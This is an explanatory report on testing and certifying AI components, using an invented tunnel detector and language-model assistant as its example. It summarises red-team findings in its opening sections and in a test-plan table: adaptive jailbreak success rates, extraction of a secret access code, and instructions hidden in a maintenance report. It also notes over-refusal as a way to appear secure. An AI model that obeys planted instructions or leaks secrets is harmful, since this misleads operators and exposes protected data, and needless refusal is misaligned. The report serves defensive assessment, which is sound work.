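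Stronger models have narrowed the gap in absolute terms but not closed it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An adaptive search succeeded in 5.02% of cases against Fable 5 and 8.75% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The two models' rates differed partly because Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. After the researchers allowed for this, the rates were 9.7% and 12.1%. An assistant that refuses everything would look secure, so an attack test also needs a check that ordinary users still get answers.

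According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, training image models on a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way. Training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

The results of adaptive attacks still depend on who carries them out. If one team fails to break a system in two weeks, a better team might succeed.

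### No leak found, few leaks, or no leaks possible

If the hypothetical supplier reports that its assistant "does not leak" an access code, the claim could mean three different things. Feng and Stiller measured how much these meanings can differ.

They defined 4,096 permitted questions by combining eight options for each of four parts of the wording. They then tested every question separately on 48 combinations of a secret and a model. At least one question revealed the secret in 30 of the combinations, and none did in the other 18.

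An assessor with less time might ask 256 of the questions, chosen at random, and report finding no leak. On average, such a sample would have missed every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking cases, because many secrets came out in response to very few questions. If seven of the 4,096 questions reveal the secret, a sample of 256 has about a 64% chance of missing them all. If only one does, the assessor has to ask 3,892 questions for a 95% chance of finding it.

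When Feng and Stiller favoured wordings similar to those that had already leaked, they found far more of the leaking questions. They still missed about as many leaking secrets as without this method, because it cannot guide the choice of questions before the first leak. In ETSI's report on security tests for AI components, as summarised by the Cypriot research centre KIOS, "passed" likewise means that the test detected no vulnerability.

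The same 256 clean answers do show, with 95% confidence, that at most 46 of the 4,096 questions leak the code, or about 1.1%. This could help estimate how often operators might see the code by accident, provided the questions resemble theirs. It offers little assurance against an attacker, who needs only one leaking question and doesn't pick questions at random.

An assessor who claims that no permitted question can cause a leak must either ask every permitted question or prove the claim from how the system works. Checking a known leak is easy, but Feng and Stiller show that proving there are none is co-NP-complete for models in general. The proof therefore faces the same exponential growth as exact verification of image networks. They identify some restricted designs for which the proof is feasible, but these are idealised models, not the ones they tested.

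A simpler solution is a reliable output filter that replaces every answer containing the code with a harmless sentence. The guarantee then holds whatever the model writes, but it covers only the forms of the code that the filter recognises, so a translated or encoded version might get through.

Even a complete check is valid only for the permitted questions and the way the computer ran the model. When the researchers processed eight questions at a time, one more secret leaked. Their search program, which could use other wordings, also extracted that secret. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the guarantee can only be a limit on the probability of a leak for each question.

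### A test plan for the tunnel

The following plan is hypothetical, and the authority would set its figures in the contract before testing starts. All attackers may adapt their methods within the time allowed.

| Attack | What the attacker knows and can do | Effort | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern hides a person from the cameras | Has a copy of the detector; can wear things but not touch the cameras | 20 working days to design patterns, then 59 staged walks with the best one | An alarm within ten seconds on every walk |
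| Wrong labels in new training footage | Supplies footage; knows the supplier's checks | 10 planted batches, in a copy of the training system | The checks stop all 10 before release |
| An altered language model | Can change the file on its way to the supplier | 5 altered files | The supplier's installation process rejects all 5 |
| Extraction of an access code | Can ask anything an operator can; knows the output filter | Every question on a fixed list, then 10 working days of free attempts | No leak |
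| Instructions hidden in a maintenance report | Can write a report that the assistant reads; knows the defence | 10 working days | No advice that contradicts the written procedures |
| Any combination | Has an ordinary maintenance login | 10 working days on a test installation | Every staged incident reaches an operator |

For the camera test, the laboratory designs the pattern, then tests it on new walks in varied positions and lighting. If the walks are independent, 59 walks without a miss support a limit of 5% on the miss rate for that pattern only, by the same rule as for the 2,995 incidents. The laboratory should also repeat the walks without the pattern, because missing a person in ordinary clothes is a different fault. If the supplier adds a thermal camera after a failed test, the attackers get time to study that too.

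Stopping all ten planted batches is still consistent with up to about 26% of such batches slipping through, so the test mainly shows that the supplier's checks work at all. The altered files are easier to deal with, because EN 304 223 requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each model component they share. The supplier can check the file it received against this hash. This reveals changes made in transit, but not changes made before the developer calculated the hash.

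The access code in the test should be a fake, so that a leak does no harm. The result should say in one sentence that no question on the fixed list caused a leak, and in another that the attackers failed to cause one in ten days of free attempts. Removing the code from everything the assistant can read would be better still. The laboratory should also ask a set of ordinary questions and fail the assistant if it refuses too many.

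The test in the last row covers the whole system, whereas the ETSI report that KIOS summarises covers only the learned component, not its integration with other parts. A red team with a maintenance login may not attack the detector at all. If it can mute the alarm on the operators' screen, nobody will come even when the detector finds the person in every image.

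## Certifying learned components in aircraft and cars

A test of 2,995 incidents is enough for the invented tunnel only because the road authority tolerates one missed incident every five years, or about one in 44,000 hours. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this limit is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

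### A billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, it runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*t*). As in the zero-miss test for the tunnel, this probability may be at most 5%, so testers need

*t* ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹ that is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years.

Testing several copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would cut the average to 114 years, but flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

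The two NASA researchers also examined whether developers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take another 340,000 years.

Other kinds of evidence also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its *n* previous uses, someone with no other knowledge should expect the next use to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is only 92%. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

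Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. A supplier could in principle generate 340,000 years of artificial tunnel video, but it would mostly learn how well its detector handles simulated smoke.

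### What DO-178C requires instead

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from measurements of the development process. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's drafters did not think the available methods gave trustworthy results. Instead, the standard uses a "design assurance level" (DAL) to require more work when a failure could have worse consequences.

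| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free test for that limit | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 340,000 years | Each condition affects its decision on its own |
| B | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | Every statement runs |
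| D | Slightly more work for the crew | No binding limit | Not applicable | None |

The numerical limits apply to failures such as worn-out hardware. For software faults, regulators accept the work prescribed for the software's assigned level instead of a numerical failure estimate.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and look for code that never ran. For example, a conventional tunnel program might contain the rule "if a vehicle stands still for ten seconds and the lane is open, raise an alarm", and the tests might never trigger the alarm. Code that never ran means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose. Together with tracing requirements to code, structural coverage gives good evidence that the program does what the engineers intended and little else.

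Nobody can trace trained weights to requirements. Measuring test coverage doesn't work either, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore produce 100% coverage, even for an untrained detector with random weights.

The approach was controversial even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini's caricature of the previous edition, DO-178B, was roughly that regulators demand a tiny failure probability that nobody can demonstrate, so they accept a method that is not sufficient. They thought good practice was evidence that a program may contain no faults, but not evidence for any particular failure rate. This is especially awkward for neural networks, because nobody expects an image detector to be free of errors.

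### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" for certifying learned components. It consists of planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the trained component meets its requirements, copes with disturbances and performs adequately on new data. The developer first defines the component's operating domain, and the evidence is valid only within that domain.

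The process has the shape of a W because it adds a second V to the one that engineers traditionally draw, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. If the tunnel detector were an aircraft component, its developer would go through the W like this:

1. **Down the first V.** The team specifies the cameras, lighting, smoke densities and permitted miss rate. It derives requirements for the data from these, collects and labels images, and trains the model.
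2. **Up the first V.** It tests the trained model on independent images, checks its response to disturbances and calculates a limit on how much worse it may perform on new data.
3. **Down the second V.** It freezes the model and converts it for the chip on board, following DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware.
4. **Up the second V.** It shows that the converted model still behaves like the one it tested, then tests the complete system.

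The fourth step is needed because developers train the model on powerful computers and then run it on a much smaller chip with different software, which can change its outputs. Under EASA's guidance, evidence from one platform is not automatically valid for another, so the developer must analyse the effect of any change. Medical device regulators instead approve some changes in advance.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA has set objectives without giving regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use. EASA asks for a quantified limit on errors on new data, but developers still have to find a convincing way to calculate one.

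The process also assumes that the developer controls the training. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a drone system built on another company's language model, so the system's developer did not control that model's training. The same would be true of the tunnel's assistant if the supplier bought the language model.

EASA separately sorts applications by the role left to people. Level 0 covers automated handling of information with no link to decisions. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions under human oversight, and at level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The tunnel detector would be level 1 because it only alerts an operator, but level 2 if it closed lanes itself. The levels do not measure danger, so the developer also needs a DAL. A level 1 assistant, for example, can mislead a pilot into a fatal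 manoeuvre.

### The documents and the first components

In September 2026, EASA gave aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific a summary of its work (EASA, 2026). EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing ED-324 jointly with the American engineering association SAE, which calls the same text ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the status of ED-324.

| Document | Coverage | Status in early December 2026 |
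|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, at levels 1 and 2 | Proposal of November 2025; consultation was due to close in February 2026 |
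| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of learned components | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

The rule proposal responds to the AI Act, which leaves aviation to aviation law. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to each area of aviation in 2026. EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

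ED-324 is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. The first edition covers only supervised learning with fixed models, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors, which separate reports will address. The committee treats the model and the processing of its data as one unit, a "machine learning constituent", which engineers can fit into the existing standards.

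The ceiling at level C makes sense given the testing time required. At that level, 100 units could complete a test of 300,000 failure-free hours in about four months. At levels A and B, certification would have to rely almost entirely on process evidence, and there is little experience to show how far such evidence can be trusted. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also initially reject learned components at those two levels.

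The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft of ED-324 concentrates too much on development and not enough on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input is disturbed, then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA has a good point, because a sound development process does not guarantee that the finished model performs well. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace a test of the tunnel detector for the same reason.

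So far, the components going through these procedures are modest:

- **Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser.** A small neural network suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted its design, operating domain, training process and test results, and the FAA agreed on how the company could show compliance. The function is at level D, where DO-178C demands no structural coverage anyway. The account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works, and describes an agreed method, not a certified product.
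- **Daedalean's traffic detector.** It finds other aircraft in camera images, so it is closer to the tunnel system. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company hoped for certification by early 2025. At the Paris Airshow that year, its representative told Scerri that it had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA.
- **A runway alignment system at level A.** FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) investigates how to assure one, but this is research beyond the scope of ED-324.

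Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's summary of September 2026 lists no approved component.

### Cars and the safety case

Carmakers divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, as when low sun blinds an intact camera. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on an assistance system outside its limits.

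A network that overlooks a pedestrian usually has no broken part, so ISO 21448 describes the danger better than ISO 26262. Engineers also need guidance on training data, which ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, provides by building on both standards. It covers how to turn safety requirements for the vehicle into requirements for the AI component and its data, analyse the causes of wrong outputs, collect evidence and monitor the component in use. ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full international standard needs. The document sets no maximum miss rate, so a manufacturer has to justify its own.

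UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires the developer to write a safety case. This is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a defined use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The standard lists many hazards and weaknesses that the argument has to address, but doesn't prescribe a particular technology or number of test miles.

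For the invented tunnel, the main claim might be that the control room learns of a person on the road within ten seconds, or else knows that the cameras cannot see. The supplier could break it down as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might question |
|---|---|---|
| In clear air, the system misses at most 1 in 1,000 incidents | 2,995 independent incidents without a miss | Did the test include people lying down? |
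| The system reports when smoke makes the cameras unreliable | Traced and tested code, trials with real smoke | Does smoke from a burning lorry look like the smoke in the trials? |
| Operators respond in time | Unannounced drills at different hours | What happens when three alarms arrive together? |

A safety case shows how the certificates and test results fit together, which makes gaps easier to notice. However, the developer writes it and tends to look for supporting evidence. A well-written case can hide a false assumption, so its value depends heavily on an independent assessor who tries to prove it wrong. A safety case also doesn't remove the billion-hour limit, because organising the argument doesn't produce missing evidence for a claim of 10⁻⁹.

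### A simple monitor around the network

Engineers can instead make the system less dependent on the network by adding a monitor, a small program that checks the network's inputs or outputs against a fixed rule. If the check fails, the system switches to a simple fallback. Engineers can trace the monitor's code to its requirements and measure structural coverage in the usual way. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues more broadly that a life-critical system must be designed so that people can verify it.

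A monitor that checks a network's outputs against a rule works best when the rule can recognise a dangerous output without solving the network's original problem. For example, if a network steers an aircraft, a monitor can reject any command that would tilt the aircraft beyond 30 degrees, regardless of how the network computed it.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) presents a particularly strong version of a safety net for collision avoidance. Engineers have already calculated the correct advice for each situation and stored it in a table. For the ACAS X family of systems, the original table takes hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

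The researchers ran their networks on every entry in the original table and stored the mistakes in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no matching entry there. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the small table corrected the rest. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

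Earlier work on exact verification proved that such networks follow selected rules, whereas this method ensures the right answer for every table entry. But Christensen and colleagues used simplified systems, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. The guarantee also covers only the points in the table, so someone has to justify how the system handles situations between them.

There is no table of correct answers for every possible tunnel image. The detector's most dangerous failure is to raise no alarm when a person is on the road. This failure is also harder to check, because a monitor would itself have to be an excellent detector to always tell an empty road from one with an overlooked person.

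A second, imperfect detector still helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the main detector misses 1 in 1,000 incidents and a simpler camera program misses 1 in 100. If the misses were independent, both would fail in 1 of 100,000 incidents. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of incidents involve smoke, and the two programs have these miss rates:

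| | Clear air | Smoke | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector | 0.05% | 5% | about 0.1% |
| Simple camera program | 0.5% | 50% | about 1% |
| Both, if independent within each condition | 0.00025% | 2.5% | about 0.025% |

Both now fail in about 1 of 4,000 incidents, 25 times as often as the simple calculation predicts, and nearly all of these failures happen in smoke.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini drew attention to designs in which one channel is "possibly perfect". If there is a 99% chance that a simple monitor contains no fault, the combined system's failure probability is at most 1% of the main system's, even for hard inputs. This is a good reason to keep a monitor very simple. The monitor must also have the right specification, because a fault-free program that measures the wrong thing offers no protection.

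According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA won't initially lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. The component still has to meet all the requirements for its assigned level.

### A monitor for the tunnel, and its price

The invented supplier could add two monitors with narrower tasks. The first measures the contrast of black-and-white boards on the tunnel wall. If the contrast stays below a set limit for three seconds, the monitor reports that the camera can't see well enough, and the control room lowers the speed limit or closes a lane. The second is a radar that raises an alarm when a large enough object stands still on the road. Radar works in smoke, so it should not fail in the same conditions as the camera, but it may miss a person lying flat.

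A laboratory could certify the contrast rule much like any other safety software. It would also have to test the boards and cameras with real smoke, and check that a crash of the detector's computer cannot disable the monitor. The certificate could then state that the system reports poor visibility, but not that the detector finds everyone when visibility is good.

The monitor would cause false alarms. If the tunnel has 40 cameras and the program checks each once a minute, it makes about 21 million checks a year. Even one false alarm per million checks would mean 21 a year, compared with two real incidents in smoke if the tunnel has 200 incidents a year. About nine in ten alarms would be false, and operators might start to ignore them. If each false alarm closed the tunnel for 15 minutes, the tunnel would be closed for about five hours a year, and the queues could cause collisions.

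The system would also be unusable at times. If exhaust haze put the contrast below the limit 2% of the time, the authority could not rely on the cameras for about 175 hours a year, even though the detector might still be working well. It would need patrols or lower speeds during those hours. A lower limit would reduce the disruption, but the detector would then run in smoke that nobody has tested it in.

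The contract should therefore cap missed smoke, false alarms and hours out of service together. Otherwise the supplier could adjust the contrast limit to meet one target while worsening the other results.

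## Keeping the certificate true when layers interact and change

Suppose a laboratory has certified that each of the five layers of the invented tunnel system fails in at most 0.1% of incidents. The servers may lose 1 incident in 1,000 to a crash, the detector may overlook 1 in 1,000, and so on up to the alarm screen. If the system misses an incident only when at least one layer fails, then

P(system misses) ≤ P(layer 1 fails) + … + P(layer 5 fails) ≤ 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%.

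This holds even if the layers don't fail independently. At 200 incidents a year, missing 0.5% means one missed incident a year, five times what the road authority agreed to accept.

Even this limit holds only if each layer performs as certified on the inputs it receives from the other layers. If the laboratory tested the detector on original camera images and the platform compresses the video first, both certificates can be correct while the system misses far more than 0.5%. Small details between layers can matter. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, found that resizing and cropping images differently changed a classifier's accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as compressing the model did.

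Errors can also grow from one layer to the next. If one step is allowed to shift an image's brightness by one grey level and the next multiplies contrast by ten, the detector can receive an error of ten levels even though both steps stayed within their limits. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) lists combining such guarantees as an unsolved research problem.

The chances of error add up too. A test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a layer that is worse than claimed. With five such tests, the chance that at least one is misleading can be as high as 25%, so the confidence that all five claims are true is at least 75%. To raise that to at least 95%, each test would need 99% confidence.

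Meeting the 0.1% whole-system target in this way would require a limit of 0.02% per layer at 99% confidence, or about 23,000 incidents without a failure for each layer. Testing the assembled system takes 2,995 incidents and automatically uses the right inputs. Separate tests still help identify which layer is at fault, but only testing the assembled system directly supports the authority's claim. That result applies to the combination the laboratory tested, and any layer can change afterwards.

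### The same weights on another chip

A detector's output depends on its weights and on the kernels that process them. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. Chips round their results, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1.

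Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, assembled 100,000 test models from parts of about 4,000 real ones and tried them on five makes of chip. Of the 87,840 that ran on all five, the outputs differed noticeably from the NVIDIA chip's for 0.2% on AMD, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on Apple. Rounding was only one of the causes. On the Apple chip, an operation that adds a border to data overwrote some of the data if the border was too wide. On the AMD chip, another operation replaced invalid numbers with values derived from nearby data, which could cause a program that checks for invalid numbers to miss a fault. The models were artificial and the inputs random, so these percentages don't predict how often a tunnel detector would fail.

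Veit argues that there is no standard for settling such disputes because nobody has written down what each kernel should compute. Veit proposes a "kernel contract" with eight parts. The example follows one of Veit's tests, for a kernel whose contract requires it to keep its running totals in 32 bits.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-PRC-01, "precision preservation" |
| Scope | Matrix multiplication |
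| Precondition | Low-precision inputs, 32-bit running totals |
| Postcondition | The output matches the reference within the tolerance |
| Tolerance | Relative error below 1 in 100,000 |
| Reference | The same calculation in 64 bits |
| Measurement | Inputs whose total is too large for 16 bits |
| Sign of a violation | The output sticks at 65,504, the largest 16-bit value |

Veit defines twelve classes of contract. Each must come with a correct kernel and a faulty one that passes ordinary tests, to prove that the contract's test can tell them apart. After a software update, a laboratory would always repeat the tests for six classes, including those for precision, the order of additions and invalid numbers. It would repeat the others only after a major version or when the release notes mention something relevant. Veit acknowledges that this rule comes from published experience, not from a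 theory. No certification body for such contracts exists yet.

A chip can also check its own matrix multiplications while it runs. To test whether *C* = *A* × *B*, it multiplies both sides by a few random columns of numbers and compares the results, which is much quicker than repeating the calculation. On an NVIDIA H100, Veit's version added 0.48% to the computing time for very large matrices but 185% for small ones. It can't detect errors smaller than its tolerance.

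A kernel contract limits numerical error, but the authority wants to know how many people the system misses. Numerical error affects that count mainly when the detector's confidence is close to the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a tiny rounding difference can turn 0.5001 into 0.4999 and prevent an alarm, but it won't change the decision for an image with a confidence of 0.9.

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) measured this effect in AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts molecular structures and returns the best-scoring of several candidates. Moving the model between two generations of Google chips changed the top-scoring candidate in 18% of 300 predictions, even with the same weights, inputs and random seed. The two best candidates often had nearly equal scores. But the answer switched between correct and incorrect in less than 4% of cases, compared with about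 10% when only the random seed changed. With higher-precision arithmetic, five kinds of accelerator agreed almost every time.

Language models are more sensitive, because one different word can change everything the model writes after it. Veit cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues with twelve set-ups that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and the number of requests processed at once. Across these set-ups, a small reasoning model's outputs diverged on 96.6% of the test questions in a common 16-bit format and on 2.2% in a 32-bit format. The tunnel's assistant could therefore start giving different advice after a change of server, even if it never chooses words at random.

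### Compressed weights

Suppliers often round a model's numbers to 8 or even 4 bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes how this disabled a camera system that measures cucumbers. The detector's last stage put box coordinates between 0 and 640 in the same table as confidences between 0 and 1. The conversion to 8 bits rounded every value in the table to a multiple of 7.71, so even a confidence of 0.85 became zero. The converted detector ran 2.43 times as fast as the original but found nothing. Leaving the last stage unconverted solved the problem but reduced the gain in speed to 1.37 times.

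A compressed model's accuracy can depend on the software and chip that run it. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), an aerial person detector scored 0.702 for accuracy before compression and 0.694 afterwards, but the same weights scored only 0.361 with the software library's default setting. Shin ran a correctly compressed image classifier on a Qualcomm chip, which did not apply the settings in the file. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Another manufacturer's software rejected a similar file, which is much safer.

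Individual decisions can change even when accuracy stays the same. Shin ran one 8-bit classifier on several processors and compared the predictions for 1,000 images. Two processors with the same kernel agreed on all 1,000, but those with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965. The uncompressed model gave identical predictions on every processor. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so an accuracy figure would not show the changes. Shin tested only one unit of each device, and a tunnel detector may behave differently. But if the hypothetical supplier changes processors, the detector may miss someone it used to detect, even though the miss rate on the certificate is still correct.

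Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compressing a chat model can make it either more or less likely to produce harmful answers. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful answer already started for it. Another 4-bit format affected neither model. Neither the number of bits nor the usual measure of lost quality predicted the result, so Kaya recommends comparing every compressed copy with its original.

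That comparison is still needed when a model scores well on knowledge questions. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), compressing one model to 4 bits lowered its score on medical questions by only 1.7%, but lowered its refusal rate for harmful medical requests by 17.8%.

### Models that their supplier can change

If the tunnel's assistant uses a language model on another company's servers, that company can change the model without the authority or even the tunnel supplier noticing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect such changes. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" to a hosted model and asked for one token, roughly a word or part of one. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each possible token. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the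 researchers compared averages over many requests.

One study followed 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. That is 0.86 per service per year, although the rate ranged from zero for some providers to 2.2 for another. All but three of the changes affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers contacted said they could not share details, and two did not reply.

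In experiments, the method could detect a single step of further training, for about $0.14 a year. But it can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the hardware alone, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. It is best used as a signal for the supplier to retest the assistant. The supplier could avoid most of the problem by running a stored copy of the model on its own servers.

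### A claim that fails although the product is unchanged

The surroundings can also invalidate a claim. Suppose the hypothetical detector misses 0.05% of incidents in clear air and 2% in smoke. If 2% of incidents involve smoke, the overall miss rate is

0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.089%,

which meets the limit of 0.1%. Some years later, more old lorries with overheating brakes use the tunnel, and 10% of incidents involve smoke:

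0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.245%.

The claim now fails by a wide margin, although nobody has changed the product. It fails whenever smoke occurs in more than about 2.6% of incidents, which at 200 incidents a year is about five instead of the usual four.

The authority already needs separate limits on the miss rate for clear air and smoke, and both stay true however often smoke occurs. The authority can then calculate the overall rate from the latest figures on how often smoke occurs. Establishing a 2% limit in smoke at 95% confidence requires 149 smoke incidents without a miss.

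Separate limits help only when the mix of known conditions changes. New lamps, for example, could raise the miss rate in both clear air and smoke. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) calls such a change in the inputs feature drift and distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes.

### Which changes need a new assessment

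Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. If the road authority moved the detector to cheaper servers with compressed weights and the detector performed worse, the authority might become the provider.

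For systems that continue to learn, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the supplier determined in advance and described in its technical file. The general definition also excludes planned changes, so the supplier of a detector with fixed weights could plan its retraining too. Writing "we will retrain when necessary" should not be enough, because it doesn't let anyone check in advance whether the retrained detector will still comply. Drift is not a modification, since nobody changes the system, but the supplier's duties to monitor the system after sale and correct faults still apply.

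The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* lists the plan's three parts. Both examples below are invented.

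| Part of the plan | Software that finds bleeding on brain scans | Tunnel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining with images from one new type of scanner | Retraining with images from one type of infrared camera |
| Method for developing, testing and releasing them | Tests on new scans from every supported scanner; no release if the software finds less than 95% of bleeds on any of them | Tests on new incidents; no release unless the limits for clear air and smoke both hold |
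| Assessment of the effects | Could the software get worse on older scanners? | Could the detector get worse with ordinary cameras? |

If the manufacturer wanted the software to find tumours as well, the plan would not cover that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

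The important difference from the EU's rules is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU's rules, the tunnel supplier assesses its own system, so it would approve its own plan unless the contract gives the authority a say.

Common Criteria certificates have their own procedure, called assurance continuity. The developer of the tunnel's security chip would describe each change and its effects in an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. After a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse earlier results. Re-assessment, by contrast, tests an unchanged product against new attacks.

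Dividing changes into minor and major works for the chip because engineers can trace which functions a change affects. They can't do this for retrained weights, so the developer of a learned component has to support the impact analysis with tests.

### Systems that keep learning

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guideline on robustness under the AI Act. The agency planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus. The guideline's most useful suggestion is to treat a system that its provider retrains periodically like one that learns automatically. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the stricter precautions for automatic learning by retraining its system by hand every month.

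The guideline also covers the feedback loops that Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to reduce. One of its examples is software that detects false reports to the police. When officers find that the software has mislabelled a report, they enter the right answer, and the provider can use an anonymised copy for the next training. But officers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and if they give less attention to reports labelled false, they may never discover which of those were true. The provider would have to have people check a random sample of reports, however the software labelled them. The hypothetical tunnel supplier would have to do the same with images in which the detector raised no alarm.

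AESIA recommends measures such as backward transfer to detect catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through retraining. Backward transfer is the change in performance on old tasks after the model has learned a new one. If the tunnel detector found 99% of people lying on the road before it learned to recognise electric scooters and 97.5% afterwards, its backward transfer would be −1.5 percentage points.

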